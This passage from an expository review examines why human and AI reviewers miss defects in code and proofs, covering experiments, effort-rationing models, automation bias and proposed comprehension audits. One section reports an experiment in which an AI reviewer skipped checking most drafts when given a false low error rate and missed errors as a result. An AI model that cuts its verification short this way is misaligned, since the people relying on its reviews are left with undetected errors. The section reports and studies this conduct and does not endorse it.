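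Giving a reviewer different information can help more than adding another similar reviewer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on papers with planted errors. In astrophysics papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the false statements about cited work. The team's own system, Skepthical, fetched and read the cited papers, and found 47% of the false statements. It had no such advantage on machine learning papers, probably because the other models' training covered that literature better.

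*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The study paired each comment by one reviewer with each comment by another on the same paper. Both comments made the same criticism of the same thing in about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans.

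This gap is exaggerated because the AI reviews were shorter. They were limited to five comments and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Two reviews with four comments each make 16 pairs of comments, so one shared criticism is 6% of the pairs. If each review has nine comments, there are 81 pairs and one shared criticism is only 1%. Length would account for roughly a doubling, which still leaves a large difference.

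Coverage is easier to interpret. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and a second human raised 26%. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, but would have raised about 61% if they had missed points independently of one another. These figures measure how much reviewers repeat one another, but not how much they all miss, because nobody knows how many real flaws the papers contained.

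### Telling accumulation from a capacity threshold

To distinguish accumulation from a capacity threshold, researchers need results for each defect as well as for the whole work. If the detection rate per defect stays at 60% while the chance of finding every defect falls from 60% to 22% and then to 1%, accumulation is enough to explain the failure. If there were a capacity threshold, the detection rate would fall sharply for defects that relate, say, five variables, while reviewers kept finding simpler defects in the same work.

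In the model, each additional defect reduces the chance of finding them all by the same proportion, so there is no sudden drop. If Scottish chemistry pupils had a 90% chance of handling each piece of information or step correctly, their success rate would fall only from 59% with five pieces and steps in total to 53% with six. Accumulation alone therefore does not explain the sharp fall that Johnstone reported at that point.

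Experimenters can also vary size and relational complexity separately, as Du and Sun did with the cake problems, where extra variables lowered accuracy but extra bars did not. If coverage is the problem, extra time should raise the number of parts at which coverage starts to fall, as in the move from 11 parts to 16. A more direct test is to show reviewers which places to compare. Those who then find the defect had probably failed to look there or to make the connection. If they still miss it with all the relevant lines side by side and plenty of time, the difficulty is more likely to be the relation itself.

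Shared misses are weaker evidence of a capacity limit. A defect that every reviewer misses may have been beyond everyone's capacity, but it may also be a simple omission that nobody thought to look for.

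## What code review experiments show about size and delocalized defects

The swapped arguments in the column change were one of 22 defects that Baum and colleagues used to test whether developers miss more in larger changes. Each participant reviewed the column change first, then two larger changes to jEdit in random order. One, the file change, moved the editor's file operations to a new way of running tasks in the background. The other, the search change, let users combine a whole-word search with a search for patterns of characters. Fifty people finished all three reviews. Most were professional developers, and none had worked on jEdit.

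On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the column change and 35% of those in the larger changes. There are also separate averages for delocalized defects and for localized defects, which a reviewer can find by looking in one place.

| Change | Lines shown | Defects | All found | Localized found | Delocalized found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 31 | 3 | 59% | 50% | 76% |
| Search | 233 | 10 | 35% | 41% | 21% |
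| File | 490 | 9 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The fall was much steeper for delocalized defects. But in the column change, reviewers caught the swap more often than the faulty checks on `from` and `to`, so a defect that spans two places isn't always harder to find than a defect in one place.

Some defects in the larger changes were hard for other reasons. For example, one could make the program stall when several tasks ran at once. For a fairer comparison, the experimenters also put two pairs of swapped arguments in the file change. Reviewers found 35% of these swaps, while 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found the swap in the column change. Among the 25 people who reviewed the file change before the search change, nine found one of its swaps and eight found the other. Among the 25 who reviewed it last, the figures were ten and eight.

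People who had just shown that they could recognise a swap still missed more than half of those in the file change. The 38 people who had caught the swap in the column change had 76 chances between them to catch one in the file change, and caught 33 (43%). The other 12 caught two out of 24.

### Overload or reduced effort

The column change always came first, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of practice and tiredness. Practice should have helped reviewers with the larger changes. Tiredness seems to have mattered little for the swaps, since reviewers found them about as often when the file change came last as when it came earlier.

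Reading speed is a more serious alternative to overload as an explanation for missed defects. Reviewers spent an average of eight and a half minutes on the column change, 27 minutes on the search change and 24 on the file change, or about 220, 520 and 1,230 lines per hour. Some of the code in the file change had only moved, so it was quicker to read. But reviewers who speed up this much could miss more defects without reaching any limit of working memory.

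The experiment may even have encouraged reviewers to hurry, because only those who found more defects per hour than the median participant could win one of the three €200 prizes. A reviewer can raise that rate by stopping after finding the easy defects. The developers who took part one at a time in a quiet room at their company found fewer defects per hour than those online (8.8 compared with 10.4), but a larger share of the defects (43% compared with 36%). They may have been better reviewers to begin with, though they also showed fewer signs of fatigue.

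If overload caused the fall, it should have been larger for people with less working memory. Baum and colleagues tested this and found nothing close to statistically significant. The test was weak because half the participants scored 45 or more out of 50 for working memory, which left little room to tell them apart. The experimenters could not tell whether reviewers were overloaded despite trying hard or put in less effort than the larger changes needed.

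Another 37 people gave up during the larger reviews. They had less practice at reviewing than those who finished, and had done worse on the column change. The 35% therefore probably overstates how well the average developer would do, and large changes may have overwhelmed some of those who gave up.

### Working memory and time

After the reviews, 45 participants took a memory test. They tried to remember sequences of three to seven letters while solving an arithmetic problem after each letter, and scored a point for every letter they recalled correctly.

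The experimenters compared these scores with the number of defects found, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the reviewer with the better memory in each pair also found more defects. A value of 1 means that the reviewer with the better memory always found more, and 0 means that they found more as often as they found fewer. For delocalized defects the correlation was 0.24, so, leaving ties aside, the reviewer with the better memory found more defects in roughly 62% of pairs and fewer in 38%. For localized defects the correlation was −0.01.

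We would expect this pattern if working memory helps people combine information from different places, though the effect is modest. The results suggest that people need a good working memory to find many delocalized defects, but that it is far from sufficient, since some people with high scores found hardly any.

Review time was more strongly associated with finding delocalized defects (0.44). In a statistical model that also accounted for review practice and setting, scoring ten points higher on the memory test was associated with finding about 0.9 more of the six delocalized defects. Reviewing for 40 minutes longer was associated with the same increase, which is a large difference given that the average total was about an hour. Time was the only factor that helped predict the total number of defects found, with one more defect for every extra 15 minutes.

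Taking 40 more minutes may not help a given reviewer find another delocalized defect. Careful people may both take longer and find more, and writing a remark about each defect takes time. The two larger reviews provide a rough check, because most people worked faster in the second one. The average time fell from 30 minutes to 21. Reviewers found fewer localized defects in the faster review (2.3 compared with 3.0), but no fewer delocalized ones (0.68 compared with 0.66). Growing familiarity with jEdit could have made up for the lost time, and the numbers are small, but if finding delocalized defects depended mainly on time, one would expect reviewers to have found fewer of them in the faster review.

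The link between working memory and finding defects is inconsistent in material other than code. In *Examining the Effects of Layout and Working Memory on UML Class Diagram*, Sharif, Park and colleagues had 89 students compare diagrams of two programs with written requirements to find defects. Each diagram came in two layouts. Scores on a test of remembering letters and numbers correlated with accuracy for only one layout of each program, and that layout differed between the programs.

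### Knowing which two places to compare

A swap in the file change involves only two variables, as in the column change, but far more code surrounds it. The column change has three parts (mostly changed methods), which make three pairs of parts, and it fits on roughly one screen, with the method just above the call. The file change has 15 parts, which make 105 pairs. Reviewers may have missed the swaps there because they never thought to compare the two lines involved.

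Reviewers found 35% of the swaps, though, so they can't have been checking pairs at random. At the pace of the column change, nearly three minutes per pair, they would have covered only eight of the 105 pairs, or 8%, in 24 minutes. A call contains the name of the method it runs, so a reviewer who wants to check it knows what to look up. But a long change contains many calls, nearly all of them correct, and nothing marks the one worth checking.

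An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, Dunsmore (2002) gave 41 computer science students up to two hours, under exam conditions, to inspect about 200 lines of Java. The code extended a library lending system, and the students had recently built a version of that system. Java is an object-oriented language, in which programmers divide a program into classes, each with its own data and methods. One line may depend on methods in several other classes.

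The code had two versions with ten defects each. Students needed information from outside the 200 lines to find some of the defects, and they had access to it. The average detection rate was 57% for the eight defects that needed outside information and 76% for the other eleven, counting a defect that appeared in both versions only once.

Detection rates for the eight defects varied widely around the average. Three had rates of 74%, 91% and 100%, while none of the other five had a rate above 50%. Two of the three conflicted with the class diagram and with what students already knew about libraries, and students could guess the third by making reasonable assumptions about the method it was in. A defect whose cause lies elsewhere is apparently easy to find if something on the page looks wrong, because the reader then has a reason to check.

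Dunsmore also had the students write down when they found each defect, which gives some idea of how they read. Most seem to have read the code from top to bottom. One defect was a call to a method named `purge`, placed several lines too early. Students had to know what `purge` did to see that the call was misplaced, and the method's code came later. Only six of the 18 students with this version found the defect, and five of them found it well after they had passed the call. These five had evidently read on instead of jumping to the code for `purge` when they first saw the call.

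Top-to-bottom reading could explain why working memory matters even for a defect that involves only two places in the code. A reviewer who still remembers "old, then new" on reaching the call to `columnMoved` may notice the conflict without looking for it. One who has forgotten can scroll back and check, but would first have to suspect a problem. On this account, memory helps reviewers notice that they need to make a comparison. Once they know that, they can easily hold the two items in mind or write them down.

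The account is plausible, but neither experiment tested it by telling reviewers which places to compare. Among Baum's participants, screen height correlated at 0.22 with the number of delocalized defects found, almost as strongly as memory did. This loosely fits the account, because a taller screen shows more of the code at once and leaves less to remember. But participants with taller screens also found more localized defects, and the developers who took part at their company tended to have taller screens, so the correlation may only reflect where people worked.

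Finding the relevant lines can't be the whole difficulty either. A quarter of reviewers missed the swap in the column change, where the two lines were close together and there was little else to read. They may have looked at both lines without considering that the arguments could be in the wrong order.

The nine students who found eight or nine of the ten defects took 71 minutes on average, while the seven who found four or fewer took 89. On average, students found only half a defect more after the first hour. They read around 150 lines per hour. Extra time seems likely to help reviewers who are skimming, but to do much less for those who have already read everything with some care.

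### Presenting related code together

If the difficulty is finding the connection, a review tool could help by showing the connected parts next to each other. Baum and colleagues had already proposed that a good review order groups related parts as closely as possible and gives reviewers information before they need it. If parts a and b of a change are related and c is not, the order a, b, c should be better than a, c, b.

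The experimenters tested this on the two larger changes by comparing some of the best orders, according to their theory, with some of the worst. They measured how many defects reviewers found per hour.

When both orders kept the parts of each file together, 18 people found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. With so few people and so much variation between them, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.11). Another 18 people used good and bad orders that could mix parts from different files. Their median was also higher with the good order, at 9.4 compared with 7.0, but their mean was slightly lower. The remaining 14 used two bad orders and did about equally well with both.

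These results are inconclusive. The experimenters had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they got only 50 and had to split them into three groups. Order may matter more for people with less working memory. In the first comparison, the 11 people with below-median scores found 10.1 defects per hour with the good order and 5.3 with the bad one (p = 0.05). That p-value was not corrected for the number of comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before it can be relied on.

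Participants did notice the difference. Asked which of the two larger changes was more complicated, 26 chose the one in the worse order and 13 chose the one in the better order. There is no sign that bad orders drove people away. The experimenters point out that 23 of the 37 drop-outs (62%) were looking at a bad order when they gave up, but 64% of the completed reviews also used a bad order.

This is also a weak test of the search explanation, which predicts an improvement mainly for delocalized defects. The outcome measure, defects per hour, combines delocalized and other defects, and the two larger changes contained only five delocalized defects.

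### Bugs that passed review at Mozilla

Experiments use planted defects and unfamiliar code, so evidence from ordinary work is also useful. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues examined 28,127 reviews of changes that entered the code of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in 2013. They report that 54% of these reviews missed bugs.

The researchers identified reviews that had missed a bug by working backwards from later fixes. A fix usually removes or replaces some lines, and the version history shows which earlier change last touched them. If that change entered the code before anyone reported the bug, the method treats it as the source. For example, if someone at jEdit corrected the order of arguments in the call to `columnMoved`, the method would trace the old line to the column change and mark its review as a miss.

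The 54% is the share of reviews that let at least one bug through. Nobody counted the bugs that reviewers caught, so the figure does not show what proportion of bugs they found. It is probably too high. Mozilla's records do not distinguish repairs from new features, so a line that a developer replaced to add a feature could count as a bug. In a manual check of 429 traced changes, 39 involved only formatting, comments or blank lines.

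Reviews were more likely to miss bugs when the change had more lines or touched more files. This would happen even if reviewers were equally careful with every line, because missed errors add up in longer work, as they do in a large spreadsheet. The study therefore confirms that large changes are riskier to approve, but not that people review them less well. Size and the other factors in the models, such as reviewers' experience, together explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in whether reviews missed bugs.

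The median change at Mozilla was 34 lines, so about half of the changes were about as long as the column change or shorter. Yet more than half of all reviews missed something, so even allowing for the faults of the method, many of the misses must have been in small changes. One possible reason is that a small change can conflict with code that it doesn't touch, which the reviewer may never see.

### Whether complexity metrics help

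Length is a crude measure of how hard code is to understand, and software engineers have devised many others. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a method and equals the number of decisions plus one. The `columnMoved` method contains three checks, so it scores four if each counts as one decision. The method that calls it contains no decisions, so it scores one.

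These scores would be the same if the arguments were in the right order, as expected of a metric that is not meant to detect defects. But the metric also does not account for the need for the two methods to agree. The total score for a program measures the branching inside its methods and omits the connections between them, which a reviewer needs to follow to find delocalized defects.

In *Why Did This Reviewed Code Crash?*, An, Khomh and colleagues compared reviewed changes to Firefox that later caused crashes with changes that did not. The changes that caused crashes were larger, with a median of 406 lines compared with 111, and touched an average of 4.8 files compared with 2. The affected files had the same median cyclomatic complexity in both groups and did not differ significantly in nesting depth or number of functions. But the classes involved in crashes had more connections, with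 a median of 12 other classes calling them compared with 7.5.

So the two groups differed in connections between classes but not in branching. We would expect this if reviewers have trouble with delocalized defects, but there is also a more mundane explanation. A mistake in code that many classes use has more opportunities to cause a crash, however well the reviewer understood the code.

Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each of Baum's two larger changes, although the search change had a total cyclomatic complexity of 83 and the file change 57. The file change was twice as long, so the effects of length and branching may have cancelled each other out. Neither study directly measured whether cyclomatic complexity predicts how well people understand code, but both give reasons to doubt that an organisation could use it to decide which changes are too complex for a reviewer.

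### The supposed limit of 400 lines

The boldest claim that code review breaks down on large changes comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. It says that defect density falls dramatically when reviewers inspect more than 200 lines at once and "is almost zero after 400". The data come from a ten-month study SmartBear ran with a group of developers at Cisco in 2006, according to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*.

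Defect density here means the number of defects that reviewers find per thousand lines, as AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* explains. Readers can easily mistake it for a detection rate. Suppose a reviewer finds ten defects per hour and spends an hour on every change, whatever its size. The density is then 100 per thousand lines for a change of 100 lines, 25 for one of 400 lines and 10 for one of 1,000. On a graph, density drops steeply and then levels off, even though the reviewer works in the same way throughout. Conley notes that reviewers in the Cisco study did seem to find defects at a fixed rate per hour.

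The same calculation with Baum's results shows how misleading density can be. Reviewers found 57 defects per thousand lines in the column change, 15 in the search change and six in the file change. They found the same share of the defects at 490 lines as at 233, though density alone would suggest that review had almost stopped working by 490. Density would have fallen even if reviewers had found every defect, because the experimenters had planted fewer per line in the longer changes.

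In everyday work, nobody knows how many defects a change contains. The Cisco figures therefore can't show whether reviewers missed more defects in large changes or whether those changes had fewer defects per line, for instance because they contained a lot of moved code.

Older advice on inspections, summarised by Dunsmore, limits reading speed instead. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal inspections at IBM, suggested at most 125 statements per hour, not counting comments. Weller, drawing on more than 400 inspections, suggested at most 200 lines per hour, and Gilb and Graham suggested about 90. These figures differ by a factor of two, partly because they count different things, but Baum's reviewers read the file change much faster than any of them allows. If the problem is time, a limit on speed makes more sense than a limit on size, because a reviewer can handle 400 lines by spending several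 hours on them. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) say in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that AI assistants increase the amount of code awaiting review, which would make a speed limit harder to keep.

### What remains of the claim of collapse

None of these studies shows a collapse in the share of defects found as code gets longer. Detection of swapped arguments fell from 76% to 35% as the change became 16 times as long. This is a serious loss, but 35% is still far above what a reviewer could achieve by marking a line at random. The results don't establish a gradual decline either, because three changes are too few to show the shape of a curve, particularly when the longest has less branching than the next longest.

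All 41 students in Dunsmore's experiment missed the same defect, a loop that deleted items from a list while going through it, which can make a program skip some items. Yet the code was only 200 lines long, and the mistake involves just two facts: the loop moves along the list, and deletion shifts what is left. Students who didn't know how Java's lists behave had no reason to think of the second. A detection rate of zero can therefore come from a gap in knowledge, without any overload.

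These experiments provide little evidence on whether reviewers reach a limit at around four related variables, because none of them varied how many places in the code a defect involves while keeping the rest of the code the same. An experimenter could plant defects that involve two, three, four or five places in changes of equal length, and point out the relevant lines to half of the reviewers. If pointing out the lines helped with two-place defects but much less with five-place defects, reviewers would probably be limited in how many variables they can relate, as well as having difficulty finding the relevant lines.

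## How time, volume and effort limit review in practice

A reviewer who could find a defect may still decide not to look for it. Checking takes time, most changes are sound, and the consequences of a missed defect often fall on someone else. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether their reviewers were overloaded or had put in too little effort. If reviewers ration their effort sensibly, review could fail long before the work becomes too complex for them to understand.

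### Deciding when to stop

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models this choice for someone checking an AI system's draft. The draft contains a defect with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each extra minute helps less than the one before. A defect takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and takes up c minutes later if the reviewer misses it.

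Suppose a change has a 10% chance of containing a defect, which would take five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if missed. The first minute of checking has a 1.8% chance of catching the defect. Each catch saves 590 minutes, so the first minute saves almost 11 minutes on average. Each further minute without a catch saves less, because it becomes less likely that there is a defect to find. After about 12 minutes, another minute of checking would save less than a minute, and a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should stop.

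In general, the best checking time is V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the chance that a change has a defect and q† = κ/(c − R) is the chance below which checking is not worthwhile. Here q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If a change is less likely than that to have a defect, the reviewer should approve it without reading it.

Defects that involve several parts of the work usually take longer to find, so κ can represent complexity in the model. The table shows the results of Lijo's formula for changes that differ from the example only in κ.

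| Average time to find a defect | Time worth spending | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 92% |
| 20 minutes | 22 minutes | 66% |
| 40 minutes | 16 minutes | 32% |
| 60 minutes | none | 0% |

As defects get harder to find, the reviewer at first spends longer on the change, then less, and finally no time at all. A researcher who measured only the detection rate would see it fall steadily to zero, although the model assumes that the reviewer could find every defect with enough time. The reviewer's ability would become visible if misses did more harm. If a miss wasted 100 hours instead of ten, the reviewer in the last row should spend 138 minutes on the change and would find 90% of the defects.

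A low detection rate can be reasonable. If the chance of a defect falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer in the first row should cut the checking time from 12 minutes to less than one, which lowers the detection rate from 92% to 15%. Defects still get through in 0.85% of changes, the same as before. In this model, a better AI system makes the work faster but no more reliable, until its errors are so rare that the reviewer stops checking.

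The choice also depends on who has to deal with a missed defect. A reviewer who counts a ten-hour problem as only one hour of lost time should, by that reckoning, check only if the chance of a defect is above 10%. Skipping the check saves the reviewer time, but the organisation loses time on any defects that get through.

Reviewers also have to estimate how likely a defect is. If the true chance is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, they save about 12 minutes per change but let through ten times as many defects. Dealing with those defects turns the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes per change. A good estimate requires a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 similar drafts and find no defects.

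The model leaves out defects that a reviewer could never find, so it cannot rule out a limit on understanding.

### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. It checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and could look up the lines of the company statements behind them one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

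When Lijo told it truthfully that 2% of drafts had an error, it looked up nothing in three out of four reviews. When told the rate was 10% or higher, it checked everything. Lijo then gave it 40 drafts, 30% of which had an error, but said the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of them and missed nine errors, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so all the misses came from not looking.

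This is almost pure rationing, but the instructions stated the costs, and the AI reviewer used them to calculate what to do. It also mostly checked everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase in checking. People rarely know how much harm a missed error would do, and they may get tired, bored or curious, so the experiment is weak evidence about human reviewers.

### More code for each reviewer

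If reviewers have a fixed amount of time, more code means less attention per line. Bodkin and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 2,000 open-source repositories. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

People still reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use, but the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024. If people write the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line fall to 35% of the earlier level, so the growth in volume could explain most of the decline.

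Comment rates measure reviewers' attention rather than their accuracy. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, or write ten comments about style and miss swapped arguments in a function call. Reviewers also comment less if an automated reviewer has already raised the obvious points.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others can review before they are accepted. In popular repositories, 84% of the pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded human participation in their review. People often leave no comments on each other's work either. In repositories with pull requests from both, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

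People's role in those reviews differed more. Among pull requests that received any review, people reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones without AI involvement, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones. A reviewer might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after glancing at an error message. The study did not adjust for the size or complexity of the pull requests, or measure whether reviewers caught defects.

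### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged (added to the program) per engineer. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

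The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more code, as the rationing explanation predicts.

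Allowing for size, month and author, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They received 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Human review seems to have thinned because of the total volume, not because people thought AI-written code needed less of it.

The consequences were milder than one might expect. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes that caused trouble, declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. If careful human review had been stopping many serious defects, these figures should have shown some effect when the share of pull requests that received it fell by almost half.

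This weakens the case for alarm but doesn't settle it. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may have focused on the riskier changes. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times compared with 1.8), and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found no sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out problems that their measures miss. For example, in the version of the column change with the extra setting, a wrong call could go unnoticed for months until someone switched the setting on.

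### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where someone fails to act because the AI system did not prompt them. A developer who approves the column change because an automated reviewer raised no objection has made an omission error. Because automated review is now so common, omission errors may be the more important kind for code.

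People can keep relying on an AI system after it has stopped being reliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves, first alone and then with advice. In one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 rounds. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five rounds, then recovered to 33% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop. They had learned to trust the advice and kept following it after it got worse, like the reviewer in Lijo's model who underestimates q.

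Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists. The difference between scores with right and wrong suggestions probably overstates the harm from wrong ones, because right suggestions may also have raised scores above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

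Liu avoids this problem by comparing people's answers before and after they saw wrong advice. Accuracy fell from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals and from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts. These losses are much smaller, but committing to an answer first may make people harder to sway, whereas a code reviewer usually sees the AI system's work before forming a view.

Reviewers who seem to trust AI too much may sometimes just be reluctant to make corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Some of them may have noticed an error but lacked the motivation to fix it.

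*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The four without bias had experts do tasks that matched their jobs, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their judgements. The survey suggests that much of the bias arose because participants lacked an incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

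Making a check easier also seems to help. In a maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), the AI system gave an answer, and some participants also saw its path through the maze highlighted. The highlighting reduced overreliance on the AI in the hard mazes, where finding the path unaided takes a lot of work. Earlier studies have found conflicting effects of time pressure on automation bias, and the effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

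### Whether complexity makes people rely on AI

If complex work takes more effort to check, people would be expected to rely on AI more as the work becomes more complex. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 papers on decisions made with AI help and found that few had considered complexity. The results they cite are mixed. In one experiment, people struggled to detect the AI's errors when they saw more features of each case. In another, complexity had no effect on performance because participants learned as they went.

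Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju followed this with an experiment, *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024), in which 258 people planned trips with AI advice. The tasks varied in how much information they involved and how predictable the outcome was. On complex and uncertain tasks, people relied more on the AI system, and less appropriately. They did not report trusting it more, which suggests that they may have relied on its advice because the task was hard.

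Liu's re-analysis makes this look less worrying. When the advice was wrong, average final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the six combinations of complexity and uncertainty, but accuracy on the same tasks varied in much the same way before people saw the advice. Averaged over all six combinations, accuracy was 47% before the advice and 46% after. Once Liu accounted for the initial answers, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

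The two analyses are compatible, because someone who switches from their own wrong answer to the AI system's wrong answer is relying on it more but is no less accurate. On this evidence, complexity reduced accuracy mostly before people saw the advice. This weakens the idea that people do badly on complex work mainly because they defer to AI. It doesn't weaken the broader claim about effort, since people may have put little effort into their first answers too. It also means that a reviewer who resists bad advice on a complex task may still have no better answer.

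### Making developers explain the work

If reviewers skimp on checking because other people bear the consequences of what they miss, an organisation can penalise reviewers who fail to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

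An auditor would choose a piece of research or development, study it, and then call in the team responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They wouldn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows. If the team failed, the company would have to halt any release that depends on the work until the team had learned what they were missing.

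The auditors would examine only a sample. If teams understand three quarters of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one project that its team doesn't understand. If teams understand 95%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully when they know they might be audited, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

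They discuss several objections to the proposal. Developers might cram before the meeting, so the notice is short and auditors can depart from their planned questions. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access might go easy on it, so the proposal favours outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose. Staff might become scapegoats for systems that nobody could fully control, so the consequences apply to the release, not to individuals. Competition could still push companies to weaken the standard unless a government imposes it on all of them.

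A more basic objection is that AI systems could do the reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied automated most of its review without a visible rise in reverts. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI review is adequate for AI development, where a mistake could matter far more than in ordinary business software. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for audits depend partly on how well AI reviewers turn out to work.

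Nobody has yet tried the audits. A proposed pilot of at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or around 52 hours per audit in total. Bodkin and colleagues concede that finding no gaps in understanding could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits could not detect the gaps.

The audits also don't require any one person to understand the whole, as long as someone on the team can answer for each important aspect. In the column change, one developer could explain the method and another the code that calls it, without either noticing that the method and the call put the arguments in different orders. Auditors would ask how the components work together, but they would expose this defect only if they asked about that particular call.

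## How reliably mathematicians find errors in written proofs

Reviewers of mathematical proofs have advantages that most code reviewers lack. Journals choose them for their expertise, they often take months to review a paper, and nearly everything they need is in the paper or the work it cites. Many are busy and unpaid, so they may still not check everything carefully, but it is harder to blame haste alone for the errors they miss.

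### Checking the lines and grasping the plan

A proof is a series of statements ending in the theorem, and each statement should follow from earlier ones or from known results. Readers check these steps line by line. They also try to grasp the overall plan, meaning what the author assumes and why the main steps should be enough to establish the theorem. Here is a short invented proof that the square root of a whole number greater than 1 is never a fraction:

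1. Let p be a prime. If p divides a², then p divides a.
2. Now let p be any whole number greater than 1, and suppose that √p = a/b, a fraction in lowest terms.
3. Then a² = pb², so p divides a².
4. By line 1, p divides a, so a = pc for some whole number c.
5. Then b² = pc², so p divides b², and by line 1 p divides b.
6. So a and b share the factor p, and a/b was not in lowest terms after all. Therefore √p is never a fraction.

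The conclusion is false, because √4 is 2, or 2/1. Line 1 is true for primes, but line 2 drops that hypothesis, and lines 4 and 5 need it, since 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. Line 2 only introduces notation, so a reader has nothing to object to there. Lines 4 and 5 look right to anyone who remembers line 1 as "if p divides a², then p divides a".

Most mathematicians would notice the mistake in a six-line proof. In a long paper, line 1 might be a lemma on page 3 and line 4 might come on page 20, with the letter p used in both places. The mistake is then a delocalized defect, much like the swapped arguments in the column change. Comparing the two lines is easy, but the reader first needs a reason to turn back. Some mathematicians write structured proofs, in which each step lists the facts it relies on, partly to give readers that reason.

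A reader who thinks about the plan can catch the mistake in other ways. They could ask why the author needed p to be prime in line 1, or test the conclusion on p = 4, which takes seconds and doesn't require finding the faulty line. But the test works only because the theorem is false. If the author had excluded perfect squares such as 4 and 9, the theorem would be true and no example could contradict it. The argument would still be wrong, because 12 divides 6² but not 6.

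### How mathematicians read short proofs

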